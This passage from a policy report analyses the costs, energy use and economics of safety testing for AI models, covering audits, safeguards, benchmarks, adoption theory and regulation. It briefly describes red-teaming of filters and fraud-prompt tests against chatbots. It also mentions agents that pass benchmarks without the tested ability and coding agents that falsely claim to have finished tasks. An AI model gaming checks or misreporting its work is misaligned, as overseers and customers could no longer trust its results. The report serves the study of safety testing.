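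At the lowest level, the auditors spend a few weeks to a few months on one system. They run their own tests, interview key staff and read some internal documents, but largely rely on what the company tells them for the rest. They might find that a model can write working attack code, or that the company's documents clearly contradict its policy.

For $1 million or more, auditors would repeat a sample of a company's own tests, read the records of its release decisions and check that the model they examined is the one customers use. They could then detect whether the company had published only its most flattering results, which a cheaper audit would probably miss. A company determined to deceive the auditors might still succeed.

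The lowest-level audit covers a single system, and its conclusions go out of date quickly. A developer that bought one for each of four releases a year would pay $1.2 million to $2.4 million. A second-level audit can cover several systems as well as the developer's general practices, so it may be better value for a developer with many models. Both kinds also take time from the developer's staff, who have to find documents and answer questions.

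### Safeguards and delay

When a test finds a dangerous ability, the developer has to add safeguards, limit access or hold the model back. METR thinks recent filters against questions about weapons probably took teams of software engineers months to develop. If each engineer costs $400,000 a year, five of them working for six months would cost $1 million.

The developer then has to test the safeguards. According to the blog post *Anthropic's Series H and Draft S-1 Point to a Bigger Shift in Frontier AI* (2026), Anthropic had people attack a newer version of its filters for more than 1,700 hours without finding a universal jailbreak, meaning a single trick that defeats the filters on every kind of question. At an assumed $100 an hour, those attacks would have cost more than $170,000.

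Filters also cost money for as long as the model is in use, because they check conversations as they happen. Anthropic reduced this extra computation to about 1%, according to the same post. For a company that spent $5 billion a year running its models, that would still be $50 million a year. A $10,000 test can therefore lead to a bill thousands of times larger, which gives a developer a financial reason to test less thoroughly.

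Delay is the hardest cost to estimate. Anthropic said in its prospectus that it had delayed pre-training a new model by more than a month to strengthen its protection against theft (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month*, 2026). It also warned investors that safety measures might slow its progress against competitors. A leading developer will therefore sometimes accept a month's wait, but this one was for security before training, so it doesn't show how long tests delay a release.

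*Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) puts Anthropic's revenue for the third quarter of 2026 at $16.8 billion, or about $1.3 billion a week. Delaying a new model would forfeit only part of this, because customers can keep using the old ones. If the new model would have raised revenue by 5%, each week of delay would cost about $64 million, more than thirty times the price of the Active Site trial. The company might recover some of that revenue later, or it might permanently lose the customers to a competitor.

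Under the same assumption, a week's delay would cost a small company with $20 million in annual revenue about $19,000, much less than an audit. The audit is therefore the greater financial burden for a small developer, whereas a leading developer can easily afford the tests but loses a lot of money while waiting for them.

### Testing six models for less than $2.50

At the other extreme, Uduimoh, Yusuf and Osho (2026), in *Context-Aware Pre-Deployment Evaluation of AI Systems*, tested six commercial models for less than $2.50 in total. They wanted to know whether the models suited Nigerian financial technology companies, most of which already use AI to detect fraud. The models had already been released, so this was the kind of test a company might run before putting another developer's model into its own product.

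In the first part, the researchers used 160 prompts to request fraudulent material, such as fake bank alerts and scripts for taking over a victim's phone number. Some were direct requests, while others were framed as education, fiction or an internal test. In the second part, the models had to label 150 messages as safe, suspicious or a scam. The researchers ran both parts three times: with no safety instructions, with general ones, and with ones that named Nigerian institutions and described local fraud. This produced 5,580 short answers, each costing less than a twentieth of a cent.

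The test found serious problems. With no safety instructions, Mistral Small produced usable fraud material for 99.4% of the prompts, but a general safety instruction reduced this to 3.1%. The same instruction made no real difference to Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 7B, whose rate went from 85.0% to 86.3%. A bank that used OpenAI's GPT-4o mini to screen messages would have frustrated many customers. The model at first flagged 81.8% of legitimate bank messages as suspicious or fraudulent, and it still flagged 48.5% when it had the Nigerian instructions.

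The $2.50 covers only the fees for using the models. The lead researcher labelled all the messages and later reviewed them, a specialist in Nigerian fraud checked every label, and one person graded 2,880 answers to the fraud prompts. If each answer took a minute to grade, the grading alone took 48 hours, which would cost $1,440 at an assumed $30 an hour, more than 500 times the model fees. Because only one person graded the answers, there was no way to measure how often a second grader would have disagreed.

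The study had other limits. The researchers wrote the messages themselves instead of collecting real ones, and used only English, although Nigerian scammers also write in Pidgin. The models were mostly small and cheap, and none had to use tools or work through a long task. The results don't show whether any of the models could help someone make a weapon or break into a network.

Uduimoh and colleagues conclude that regulation is lacking, not money or technical skill. This seems right for a test like theirs, because a company that can afford to use a model can also afford to ask it a few hundred questions. The argument doesn't extend to uplift trials or audits, where computing is a small part of the cost.

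### The bill as a share of revenue

A testing budget of $1 million a year could cover a lowest-level audit at $450,000 and a new set of expert questions at $400,000, leaving $150,000 for computation and red teaming. It could not cover an uplift trial on the scale of Active Site's.

The programme would cost a company with $50 billion in annual revenue 0.002% of that revenue. Anthropic was close to this size in late May 2026, with revenue running at about $47 billion a year, according to R&D World. Testing would take 0.2% of revenue at a company with $500 million a year and 5% at one with $20 million. If the smallest company kept a tenth of its revenue as profit, testing would use up half of that profit, and many start-ups make no profit.

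The large company's main advantage is its revenue, since having more models lowers the cost per model only a little. A company with ten models could reuse the questions, but it would still pay $640,000 per model if it bought an audit, computation and red teaming for each.

The leading developers almost certainly spend much more than $1 million. Anthropic estimated that safety work used about 6% of its computation for AI research and development in one week of July 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). If that week was typical, $60 million of every $1 billion spent on this computation would go to safety. The cost of testing alone can't be calculated from this figure, which covers all safety work and excludes salaries and outside auditors.

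A small developer may not need the $1 million programme either. The Frontier Model Forum's sequence allows it to stop after the automated benchmarks if its model is weak enough. For a company with $20 million in revenue, spending $10,000 on existing tests would take 0.05% of that revenue. Cost is therefore a good explanation for why a start-up skips an uplift trial or an audit, but not for why a company as large as Alibaba published no dangerous-capability evaluation of its flagship model.

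## How the cost and energy of testing change over time

The computing cost of running a model at a fixed level of ability falls several times over each year, but testing the newest models gets more expensive because the tasks are longer and the models do better with more computation. The falling price mainly helps developers a year or so behind the leaders, while the leaders have to pay for the longer tests.

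### The falling price of a fixed ability

In a 2025 talk, *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence*, Cottier estimated that the price of reaching a given benchmark score was falling between 9-fold and 900-fold a year. The data came from Cottier's research group, Epoch AI. For example, the price of matching GPT-4 on doctoral-level science questions had fallen 40-fold a year.

Newer estimates of how fast prices are falling are much lower. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, found that prices fell about 5- to 10-fold a year between April 2024 and November 2025. They priced whole benchmark runs instead of single tokens. This makes a difference because reasoning models, which write out their working at length before they answer, can be cheap per token and still cost more per run. Their data also leave out 2023, when prices may have fallen unusually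 fast.

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) gives the same rough range and calls the group's earlier price data not ideal as evidence. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to score 27% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard math problems. Eight months later, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million. GPT-5.2's tokens cost more, so the total cost fell about threefold, equivalent to roughly fivefold per year.

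Rates of decline varied widely around the average. In Gundlach and colleagues' data, the price of achieving scores in the highest range on the science questions fell 31-fold a year, but the price of achieving scores in the lowest range fell only 1.7-fold. A start-up with a simple model that is already cheap to test will therefore save little from further price declines. The estimate for software repair was uncertain enough to be consistent with no decline.

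Better algorithms cut costs about threefold each year and better chips about 1.3-fold, and competition between sellers lowers prices further. Developers can also spend more on training to get a smaller model that is cheaper to run. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites an estimate that 10 to 100 times more training computation can make a model about ten times cheaper to use.

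Competition was especially strong in 2026. On 30 July, OpenAI cut the price of its small model GPT-5.6 Luna by 80%, to $0.20 per million input tokens and $1.20 per million output tokens (Woolf, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic cut their LLM prices by up to 80%*). GPT-5.5, the company's flagship eleven weeks before Luna came out, cost $5 and $30 for the same amounts. Luna beat it on 9 of the 23 benchmarks that *From BERT to Frontier Agents* (2026) compared, and did best on practical work. In August, a user could therefore get roughly GPT-5.5's abilities for 4% of its token price.

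A price cut like this helps outside testers much more than it helps the developer, which doesn't pay the retail price.

### The cost formula

Four numbers determine most of the computing cost of a test:

**computing cost = tasks × repeats × tokens per attempt × price per token**

*Risky-Bench* (2026), a test of how safely AI agents behave in everyday tasks, used about 1,000 attempts per model, each averaging 100,000 input tokens and 50,000 output tokens. DeepSeek-V3.2 cost $0.28 per million input tokens and $0.42 per million output tokens, so testing it cost $49 ($28 for input and $21 for output). The same number of tokens would cost $1,050 at the prices the paper lists for Claude Haiku 4.5 ($3 and $15), although the paper's rough estimate for that model is $500.

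The price per token is an average of very different prices. An agent sends its instructions, files and earlier results back to the model at every step, and sellers charge less for text they have stored from the previous step. On the model marketplace OpenRouter, an ordinary input token costs nearly 8 times as much as a stored one, and an output token costs 28 times as much, according to OpenRouter's *State of AI, 2026* (2026). Two tests with the same number of tokens can therefore cost very different amounts.

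Suppose a test cost $10,000 last year. If the price per token falls fivefold and nothing else changes, the same test now costs $2,000. But if testing this year's best model requires tasks that use ten times as many tokens per attempt, the new test costs $20,000, twice what last year's test cost at the time.

A fivefold fall in price is optimistic for the newest models. Much of the fall in the price of a fixed ability comes from switching to a smaller model, but a developer has to run its flagship model to test it. Du (2026), in *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, found that token prices halved every 1.1 years for the cheapest models and every 1.55 years for mid-priced ones. Woolf notes that OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 Sol at the same price as its predecessor, GPT-5.5. If the price per token doesn't fall, the $10,000 test would cost $100,000.

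The formula also applies to each version of a model that the developer tests. The research group EleutherAI saved 154 snapshots of each of its 16 small Pythia models. Running standard question sets on all of them could cost more than training the models did, according to *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck*. A small developer that wants to track how a dangerous ability develops during training has to choose carefully which snapshots to test.

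### Why the newest models cost more to test

Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running the best available model on their benchmarks rose 3- to 18-fold a year, while the price of achieving any given score fell. Some models cost thousands of dollars to run on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software repair tasks.

The UK AI Security Institute measured how the extra computation affects test scores. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) gave six models from Anthropic and OpenAI far more tokens than usual on five benchmarks. The models could also submit up to 999 answers per attempt. The table shows how much the average score rose between the usual token limit and the higher one.

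| Benchmark | Usual limit (tokens per attempt) | New limit | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 points |
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 points |
| TerminalBench (command-line work) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 points |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software repair) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 points |
| HealthBench (medical advice) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 points |

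Spending more on tokens was clearly worthwhile on some tests but achieved almost nothing on others. On the medical test, raising the token limit more than 600-fold barely changed the result. In half of the attempts, though, the researchers told the model whether each answer was right. On Humanity's Last Exam, the gain was 15.5 points with this feedback and 8.3 without it. A hacker gets similar feedback because an attack either works or fails, but someone following a model's advice in a laboratory may wait days to find out whether it worked.

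Hacking is also where extra computation matters most for safety. The institute had already run ten models on 71 hacking puzzles, with five attempts at each puzzle and up to 50 million tokens per attempt. All ten were still improving at 50 million tokens, so even this test understated what they could do. If every attempt had used its full allowance, each model would have used 17.75 billion tokens, which would cost $17,750 at an assumed average of $1 per million. The actual cost would be lower because an attempt ended when the model solved the puzzle.

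A low token limit is also more misleading for newer models. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models mostly stopped improving early as they used more tokens, while the later ones usually kept improving. A developer that keeps last year's limit to save money may therefore miss most of its new model's improvement.

METR deals with this by running agents until their performance stops improving. In *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?*, Ord used METR's data to compare the cost of an agent's work with the time a person would need for the same task. At its cheapest, OpenAI's o3 cost about $40 for each hour a person would need. On tasks that would take a person an hour and a half, the longest o3 could complete in half of its attempts, it cost $350 per hour.

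Ord saw moderate evidence that the hourly cost of the best agents was rising. Others dispute this, and some of the prices for OpenAI's models were estimates. But longer tasks make tests more expensive even if the hourly cost stays the same. At $40 an hour, one attempt at a 90-minute task costs $60, and one at a 16-hour task costs $640.

Cottier thought that evaluating new abilities thoroughly and on time might cost millions of dollars a year. The argument for spending this much is that these abilities soon become cheap enough for many more people to use. As their cost falls, more developers will also soon have models that need the same tests. If the cost of a test falls to a fifth each year while the number of developers that need it grows tenfold, the industry's total cost doubles each year, although each developer pays only a fifth as much.

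### How far testers can shorten a test

Question sets are easy to shorten because many of their questions are redundant. According to *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck*, researchers cut the computation for HELM, a large Stanford collection of language tests, 100- to 200-fold and still ranked the models in nearly the same order. Another group replaced the 14,000 questions in the MMLU exam with 100 and got scores within about 2% of the originals.

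The same article puts the limit for agent tests at a 2- to 3.5-fold reduction. These tests have only dozens or hundreds of tasks, and each remaining task still takes many steps. The figure comes from Ndzomga, who kept only the tasks that between 30% and 70% of earlier agents had solved. This removed 44% to 70% of the tasks and barely changed the ranking of the agents.

It did not predict their scores nearly as well, especially when agents used an unfamiliar scaffold. Ndzomga advises against using the method for absolute claims about ability. Safety thresholds depend on such claims, because a developer needs to know whether its model can break into a network, and a ranking against rival models doesn't show that. The method also leaves out the tasks that most earlier agents failed, which is where a new dangerous ability would first appear. It is better suited to routine checks on minor updates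 than to deciding whether to release a new flagship model.

Testers can also stop an attempt once its result looks clear. Shi, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *EarlyEval*, trained two small programs on more than 21,000 past attempts at three agent benchmarks. One estimates the chance that the agent will succeed and the other the chance that it will fail, for example because it keeps making the same edit and getting the same error. If either chance is high enough, the system ends the attempt and records the predicted result. Stopping early saved 13% to 26% of the steps and up to 44% of the input tokens, and changed an agent's score by only one or two percentage points on average.

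A tester can both run fewer tasks and stop attempts early, because these reduce different parts of the cost formula. Halving the number of tasks and using a third fewer tokens per attempt would cut the cost by two-thirds.

But these errors are more serious in a safety test than on a leaderboard, because a tester could stop a model shortly before it succeeded at a cyberattack and record the attempt as a failure. On TerminalBench, at one of the recommended settings, about 11% of the attempts that the system stopped and counted as failures would have succeeded, and one agent using Claude Opus 4.5 scored 4.6 points too low.

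A cautious tester could stop only the attempts that seem certain to succeed. On SWE-bench Verified, this saved about 11% of the steps, and 94% of the predictions of success were correct. These predictions were much less reliable on TerminalBench, and the system made hardly any on the third benchmark.

The cost and energy of tests in which the agent trains a model barely fall over time. MLE-Bench gives the agent 24 hours on a chip for each of its 75 competitions, or 1,800 chip-hours in total, and cheaper tokens don't reduce this. A tester can shorten the time limit, but then the test no longer measures what the agent can do in a day.

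### Having AI write, run and grade the tests

AI systems already run many tests and grade the answers, and using a smaller model as the grader can cut the cost. In PaperBench, grading each reproduced paper costs $66 with OpenAI's small model o3-mini and would cost about $830 with the larger o1.

AI grading adds to the cost of computing, but the total can still be small. *Every Eval Ever* (2026), a project that collects test results in a common format, assumed that a typical evaluation uses 120,000 tokens, or 192,000 with an AI grader. It estimated that running all 230,000 evaluations in its calculation on a very cheap model, without a grader, would cost $4,140. Human grading is far more expensive, as the Nigerian fraud study showed. An AI grader could have done most of that work for a few dollars, with a person checking a sample.

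Nobody seems to have published a good measurement of how much developers save by having AI write new tests. A model can draft hundreds of questions or a simulated company network in an afternoon, but someone still has to check that the answers are right, the tasks are possible and a model can't pass by cheating.

Checking tests is hard even when people write them. Ndzomga cites a review that found that seven of ten widely used agent benchmarks either let agents pass without the ability being tested or accepted wrong results. In the original version of TAU-bench Airline, an agent that did nothing passed 38% of the tasks. If AI makes drafting tests almost free, most of the cost will come from checking them, which takes an expert when the tests cover dangerous biology or new kinds of cyberattack.

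### Costs that do not fall with the price of computing

Experts' time does not get cheaper when chips improve. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) argues that replacing worn-out tests gets more expensive as models improve, because only harder questions can still distinguish the best models. Fewer people can write those questions, and they need years of professional practice that money can't speed up. The argument rests on an economic model rather than records of what developers have paid, but it fits METR's observation that models beat most benchmarks within months.

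The cost of laboratory work also falls slowly. A better model doesn't make cells grow faster, and the eight weeks that novices spent in Active Site's laboratory would not be shorter with another model. A better model may even make a trial more expensive, because if most people can finish the easy tasks with its help, researchers have to design and pilot harder ones.

The $1 million programme in the previous section shows how much this limits the savings. If its spending on computation and red teaming fell from $150,000 to $30,000, the total would fall by only 12%, to $880,000. A rise of about 14% in the cost of the audit and the questions would cancel the saving.

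If a developer runs only question sets and automated red teaming, its testing costs fall almost as fast as the price of computing. Cheaper computing therefore helps these cheap tests spread much more than it helps uplift trials and audits.

### Who can get the computing power

The total supply of computing power is large compared with what tests need. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) estimates that the combined computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grows 2.5-fold a year, and that a dollar buys 49% more chip performance each year. The largest known data centre has the capacity of 1.5 million H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip. One pass of RE-Bench takes between 56 and 336 hours on a single H100, an amount of computation that the whole data centre could do in less than a second.

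For a leading developer, the main drawback of using those chips for testing is that they can't train a model or serve customers at the same time. Epoch AI estimates that the cost of training leading models rises 3.5-fold a year. If the cost of testing doubles each year, as in the $10,000 example, it takes up a smaller share of the developer's budget each year. If it grows 18-fold, the top of the range that Gundlach and colleagues found, the cost of testing relative to training rises about fivefold in a single year.

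Universities and independent evaluators usually have to rent chips. *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time* (Phillips, 2026) reports that the price of renting AI chips rose in 2026 while token prices plunged. Cheaper tokens help outsiders who test a model through its developer's website, but those who run a downloaded model on rented chips, or train new models as part of a test, pay the higher rents.

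Running RE-Bench eight times on each of five snapshots would take up to 13,440 H100-hours, or up to $33,600 at $2.50 an hour. If rental prices doubled, the same runs would cost up to $67,200. A leading developer could easily afford that, but it could prevent a university group from running the test.

### Energy

An H100 draws up to about 0.7 kilowatts, so one pass of RE-Bench uses roughly 40 to 235 kilowatt-hours (kWh). Doubling this to allow generously for cooling and the rest of the server gives 80 to 470 kWh. Epoch AI equates a gigawatt with the needs of roughly a million American homes, or one kilowatt each, so 470 kWh would supply one home for about 20 days. This estimate covers only the computing the agent uses for its research tasks, and running the agent itself takes additional energy.

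A training run that drew 100 megawatts, about a tenth of the power of the largest data centres, for 90 days would use 216 million kWh, about 460,000 times as much energy as the most demanding pass of RE-Bench.

Everyday use also takes far more energy than a single test. Google reported in 2025 that the median text prompt to its Gemini app used 0.24 watt-hours, so a test that uses 470 kWh takes as much energy as about two million prompts. A service that answered 100 million of them a day would use that much in less than half an hour.

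Long agent tests use more energy than short prompts, but developers rarely publish how much energy they use. A test's price gives a rough upper limit. If the entire $17,750 for the hacking puzzles were spent on electricity at an assumed $0.10 per kWh, the test would use 177,500 kWh, less than 0.1% of the energy for the training run. The true figure must be far lower, because most of a token's price covers chips, buildings and staff.

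Energy efficiency is improving more slowly than prices are falling. Gundlach and colleagues cite experiments in which efficiency improved 3.1-fold from 2023 to 2025 on the same hardware, or about 1.8-fold a year. If tests needed ten times as many tokens each year, their energy use would grow almost sixfold a year. After three years, a test that now uses 470 kWh would need about 86,000 kWh, still only 0.04% of the energy used in today's training run.

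Energy is therefore not a good reason for any developer to skip a test. The electricity for the most demanding pass of RE-Bench would cost about $47 at the same assumed price, compared with $840 to rent the chips. Energy could still affect outside testers indirectly. Phillips expects higher borrowing costs and political opposition to new data centres to make AI more expensive to provide, and a shortage of buildings with power would push chip rents up further.

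## When a firm adopts a costly practice

Falling costs let more developers afford safety tests, but a company that can afford a test may still see no reason to run it. Economists have studied decisions like this since the 1950s, mostly on farms and in factories, where new methods usually spread slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again. Geroski's *Models of Technology Diffusion* describes two main explanations for this S-shaped curve. In imitation models, firms learn about a practice from earlier adopters, and those that have not adopted it lack information. In threshold models, each firm adopts the practice once it is profitable for a firm of its size. Publicity about good testing could persuade a company that knows too little about it, but not one that would lose money by testing.

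### Copying earlier adopters

Mansfield (1961), in *Technical Change and the Rate of Imitation*, examined how twelve innovations spread among firms in four industries. In Mansfield's model, a firm is more likely to adopt a technique if many others already use it and if it is very profitable, and less likely if it requires a large investment. David (2003), in *Zvi Griliches on Diffusion, Lags and Productivity Growth*, gives the simplest version of the model:

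**yearly increase in the share of adopters = n × P × (1 − P)**

P is the share of firms that have adopted the practice, and n measures how readily the others follow once they hear about it. If n is 0.5, the share grows by about 2.4 percentage points a year when 5% of firms have adopted, by 12.5 points at 50%, and by 2.4 points again at 95%. Growth is slow at first because there are few adopters to copy, and it slows again near the end because few firms are left to persuade.

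Under this equation, adoption can't start unless someone has already adopted. Frank Bass's model, from *A New Product Growth for Model Consumer Durables* (1969), adds people who buy without copying anyone. *The Bass Model* gives a version in which the chance that a non-adopter adopts is p + q × the share who already have. If p is 2% a year and q is 40%, the chance is 2% at the start and 22% once half have adopted. The model predicted the size and timing of the sales peak well for eleven consumer products.

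Firms can take a long time to copy even a profitable technique. Mansfield (1965), in *Innovation and Technical Change in the Railroad Industry*, found that the diesel locomotive took about 15 years to reach all the major American railroads, and centralised traffic control took 25. David's *Technology Diffusion, Public Policy, and Industrial Competitiveness* reports that nine of the twelve innovations in Mansfield's sample took at least ten years to reach all the major firms. Leading AI developers release new models every few months, so if safety testing spread this slowly, some developers would release many generations of models before adopting it.

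Anthropic published the first safety framework in 2023 and has since said that it hoped to start a "race to the top", in which other companies would introduce similar policies. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI policy research organisation GovAI, counts eleven companies that have done so. The timing alone doesn't show that they were copying Anthropic, because many of them had also promised governments at the Seoul summit that they would publish a framework, and their models were becoming more dangerous at the same time.

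Companies can also copy a firm that weakens its commitments. Anthropic revised its framework in February 2026, and GovAI worries that others will use the revision as an excuse to weaken their own.

Young (2016), in *Innovation Diffusion in Heterogeneous Populations*, distinguishes contagion, social influence and social learning as ways an innovation spreads. A developer might adopt a safety test through contagion after hearing about it from another company, through social influence because it feels out of place without a safety framework once its competitors have one, or through social learning after seeing that testing has worked well for others. Social learning is especially hard here because developers can't observe a disaster that testing prevented in the way a farmer could observe a neighbour's corn.

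### Hybrid corn and the reaper

The classic study of how profit affects diffusion is about hybrid corn, which seed producers make by crossing specially bred lines. *Hybrid Corn* (Griliches, 1957) fitted S-shaped curves to its use across the United States and compared when each area started, how fast use grew and where it levelled off. *Hybrid Corn and the Economics of Innovation* (Griliches, 1960), a shorter account, explains all three mainly by profit.

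Parts of Iowa planted 10% of their corn acreage with hybrids by 1936, while parts of Alabama did not reach 10% until after 1948. The South lagged partly because breeders had to develop separate hybrids for different climates and growing seasons, and seed companies started with the areas where they expected to sell the most. Good hybrids for the South began to appear only in the mid-1940s, partly because public research stations there had produced little of importance before then.

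Once hybrid seed was available, its use grew fastest where farmers gained the most. Hybrids yielded about 15% to 20% more almost everywhere, but a 20% increase adds 10 bushels to an acre that yields 50 and only 4 to an acre that yields 20. Farmers with more acres of corn also gained more in total. By 1959, nearly all the corn in most of the Corn Belt was hybrid. In the dry western parts of Nebraska, Kansas and South Dakota, the hybrid share had levelled off at about 30% to 60%, because the seed was profitable only on better or irrigated land.

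Sociologists objected that farmers' beliefs and social contacts mattered too. Griliches accepted that these might explain which farmer in an area planted hybrid corn first, but thought they mostly cancelled out when regions were compared. David instead criticises Griliches for paying too little attention to fixed costs. Hybrid corn needed more fertiliser and water and better weed control, so a farmer might have to buy tanks or dig a well. Because of these costs, some farmers who knew all about hybrid corn could still be right not to plant it.

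David had come to this view by studying the mechanical reaper, a horse-drawn machine for harvesting grain. Cyrus McCormick patented his reaper in 1834, but farmers did not buy reapers in large numbers until the mid-1850s. A reaper cost the same on any farm and saved wages on every acre, so it paid only above a certain acreage. According to the Richmond Fed, David argued that most farms were too small at first. Farms then grew, while rising wages lowered the acreage needed to justify a reaper. Some small farmers got around the threshold by sharing or hiring the machines.

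*A contribution to the theory of diffusion* (David, 2025), which dates from 1969 but was only recently published in a journal, belongs to this early work on thresholds. In its model, firms above a threshold size adopt, so the share of adopters grows as the threshold falls. If the threshold falls at a steady rate and firm sizes have a suitable spread, adoption follows exactly the same S-shaped curve that imitation produces. A chart of how many AI developers test each year therefore couldn't show whether they were copying each other or responding to lower costs.

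### The smallest developer that would test

A threshold model for safety testing needs three numbers. F is the fixed cost per year, such as building tests and hiring auditors. The private benefit, b, is what the developer itself gains from testing per dollar of revenue, for example by avoiding lawsuits and lost customers. The variable cost, v, is what it spends per dollar of revenue, including the safeguards and delays that follow from the tests. A developer with revenue R gains bR and spends F + vR, so testing pays only if its revenue is above this threshold:

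**smallest adopter's yearly revenue = F ÷ (b − v)**

If F is $1 million and b − v is 0.1%, testing is profitable for developers with more than $1 billion in revenue. Reducing F to $100,000 lowers that threshold to $100 million. In an imaginary industry of 30 developers, where three have revenue above $1 billion and nine have revenue above $100 million, this would raise breadth from 10% to 30%.

But if b is not above v, lowering F won't make testing profitable. For example, if b is 0.1% and v is 0.2%, a developer with $1 billion in revenue gains $1 million from testing, while safeguards and delays cost it $2 million. Even if the tests themselves are free, it loses $1 million, and a developer with $10 billion in revenue loses $10 million.

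Delay alone can have this effect. If a new model would raise revenue by 5%, releasing it a week late costs about 0.096% of a year's revenue (5% ÷ 52). With a fixed cost of $1 million and a margin of 0.1% before any delay, one such week a year raises the annual revenue at which testing pays from $1 billion to $26 billion. With a second week, testing is unprofitable for every firm. Eliminating a one-week delay would therefore increase adoption more than cutting the fixed cost by 90%, because it would lower the threshold to $1 billion rather than $2.6 billion.

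### Harm to outsiders

A developer probably gains least from testing for the most severe risks, because most of the victims would be neither its customers nor its owners. If a chatbot gives a bank's customers bad advice, the bank can complain or switch to another developer, but people who catch an engineered virus may never have heard of the company whose model was used to help make it.

Suppose a start-up is worth $100 million. Each year there is a 1 in 10,000 chance that its model will enable a disaster that causes $100 billion of damage and that testing would have prevented. The expected damage is $10 million a year, so a testing programme that cost $1 million a year would be worth ten times that to society. But the company can't lose more than the $100 million it is worth, so its own expected loss is at most $10,000 a year. Even if someone else paid for the tests, the company would lose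 money if the resulting safeguards cost more than $10,000 a year.

The probability is invented, and the real one would be very hard to estimate. The company's owners and staff would also suffer in a pandemic, and a disaster might lead governments to shut down much of the industry. This gives every developer some reason to care about severe risks. But a company's own tests don't protect it from a disaster caused by a competitor's model, so it may prefer to let others pay for testing.

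Severe harm also fits the formula poorly because it doesn't grow with revenue. A small developer's model can be as dangerous as a large developer's, yet under the formula, small developers are the least likely to test.

None of this means that every developer should run every test. David warns against promoting the widest possible use of a technology, because the best level of use for society is only sometimes higher than the level the market produces.

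### What would change the decision

The table starts with a case in which no developer gains from testing, with F at $1 million, b at 0.1% and v at 0.2%. All the figures are illustrative.

| Change | F | b − v | Smallest developer that would test |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $1 million | −0.1% | None |
| Ten developers share the fixed cost | $100,000 | −0.1% | None |
| Cheaper safeguards and shorter delays cut v to 0.05% | $1 million | 0.05% | $2 billion |
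| A 30% chance of a fine of 1% of revenue | $1 million | 0.2% | $500 million |
| Buyers who bring in 5% of revenue insist on testing | $1 million | 0.9% | About $111 million |
| The same fine, with a shared fixed cost | $100,000 | 0.2% | $50 million |

A penalty for not testing raises b, because a developer that tests avoids the expected fine, but the effect depends on the form of the fine. If the expected fine were a flat $1.5 million, it would exceed the fixed cost by $500,000. That would cover the net variable cost only for developers with revenue below $500 million, so they would test, while larger developers would find it cheaper to risk the fine.

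A contract condition also raises b. If the developer keeps 20% of the revenue from these buyers as profit, as assumed in the table, losing them would cost it profit equal to 1% of its total revenue. A start-up with $20 million in revenue would need to get about a quarter of it from such buyers for a $1 million programme to pay for itself. Few start-ups are likely to get that much from them unless they sell mainly to banks, hospitals or governments.

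A shared test lowers F, which helps only if b is already above v. It may not lower F as much as the table suggests, because each developer still has to learn to use the test. David cites a study of 26 projects that transferred industrial technology to new sites, where passing on the know-how made up 19% of the total cost on average. Sharing filters or other safeguards could also lower v.

### Motives and choices the formula leaves out

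Company size is a poor guide to which AI developers adopted safety practices first. Anthropic published its safety framework in 2023, before Google, a far larger company. Besides persuading competitors, Anthropic wanted the framework to act as an "internal forcing function" that would make its own staff treat important safeguards as requirements for launching a model. If a company's leaders and staff care about safety for its own sake, they may pay for testing that loses money. A company may also pay for such testing to build a reputation that helps it recruit researchers who worry about AI.

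Fear of regulation can also make early testing worthwhile, since a company may hope to show that a law is unnecessary or to influence its contents. GovAI notes that the companies' frameworks became a foundation for regulation, including in California. Early adopters may therefore have helped set rules they already knew how to meet, though this doesn't show that they planned to.

The formula also treats testing as a single yes-or-no decision, whereas most firms start small. Almost no Iowa farmer planted all his corn with hybrid seed the first time. Mansfield found that railroads took nine years on average to go from 10% to 90% diesel locomotives, and some took 14 or more. A developer might start with a question set and add expert red teaming years later, so its first published test is weak evidence of how thorough its testing will become. It can also stop testing whenever money is short, whereas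 a railroad has already bought its new locomotives.

Some safety work improves the product, so b can be well above v for one test and below it for another. Customers don't want a coding agent that falsely claims to have finished a task, and a developer that tests for this can sell a better agent. Most customers wouldn't notice any benefit from a biology trial. This difference may help explain why Alibaba's and Z.ai's models refuse everyday harmful requests much more reliably than expert virology questions. China's security assessments, though, also raise the private benefit of testing for everyday harms.

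## What governments require, and of whom

A law can make testing worthwhile for a company that would otherwise lose money on it, but this depends largely on whether the law requires tests or only disclosure. A developer that is required to test breaks the law if it releases a model without checking it for dangerous abilities, whereas one that is only required to disclose can comply by describing whatever testing it did, even if that was very little.

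California, New York and Illinois mainly require developers to publish information, and most of these requirements apply only to very large companies. The European Union requires tests of the models trained with the most computing power. China requires tests of almost every public chatbot, but mostly to find banned content. The table shows the requirements as of early December 2026.

| Regime | Who is covered | What it requires around release | Who checks | Maximum penalty | Start |
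|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Developers above 10²⁶ training operations; most duties only above $500 million in revenue | Publish a report; large developers include risk assessments | Attorney general | $1 million per violation | January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | Same | Much the same | New state office, attorney general | $1 million, then $3 million | January 2027 |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Same | Much the same, plus a yearly outside audit of large developers | Auditor, state agency, attorney general | $1 million, then $3 million | January 2027; audits from 2028 |
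| US executive order 14409 | Models above a classified hacking threshold | Nothing compulsory; developers may give the government up to 30 days' access | National Security Agency and others | None | June 2026 |
| EU AI Act | Models above 10²⁵ operations, and others the Commission designates | Evaluate the model, try to make it misbehave, reduce the risks | The Commission's AI Office | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | August 2025; fines from August 2026 |
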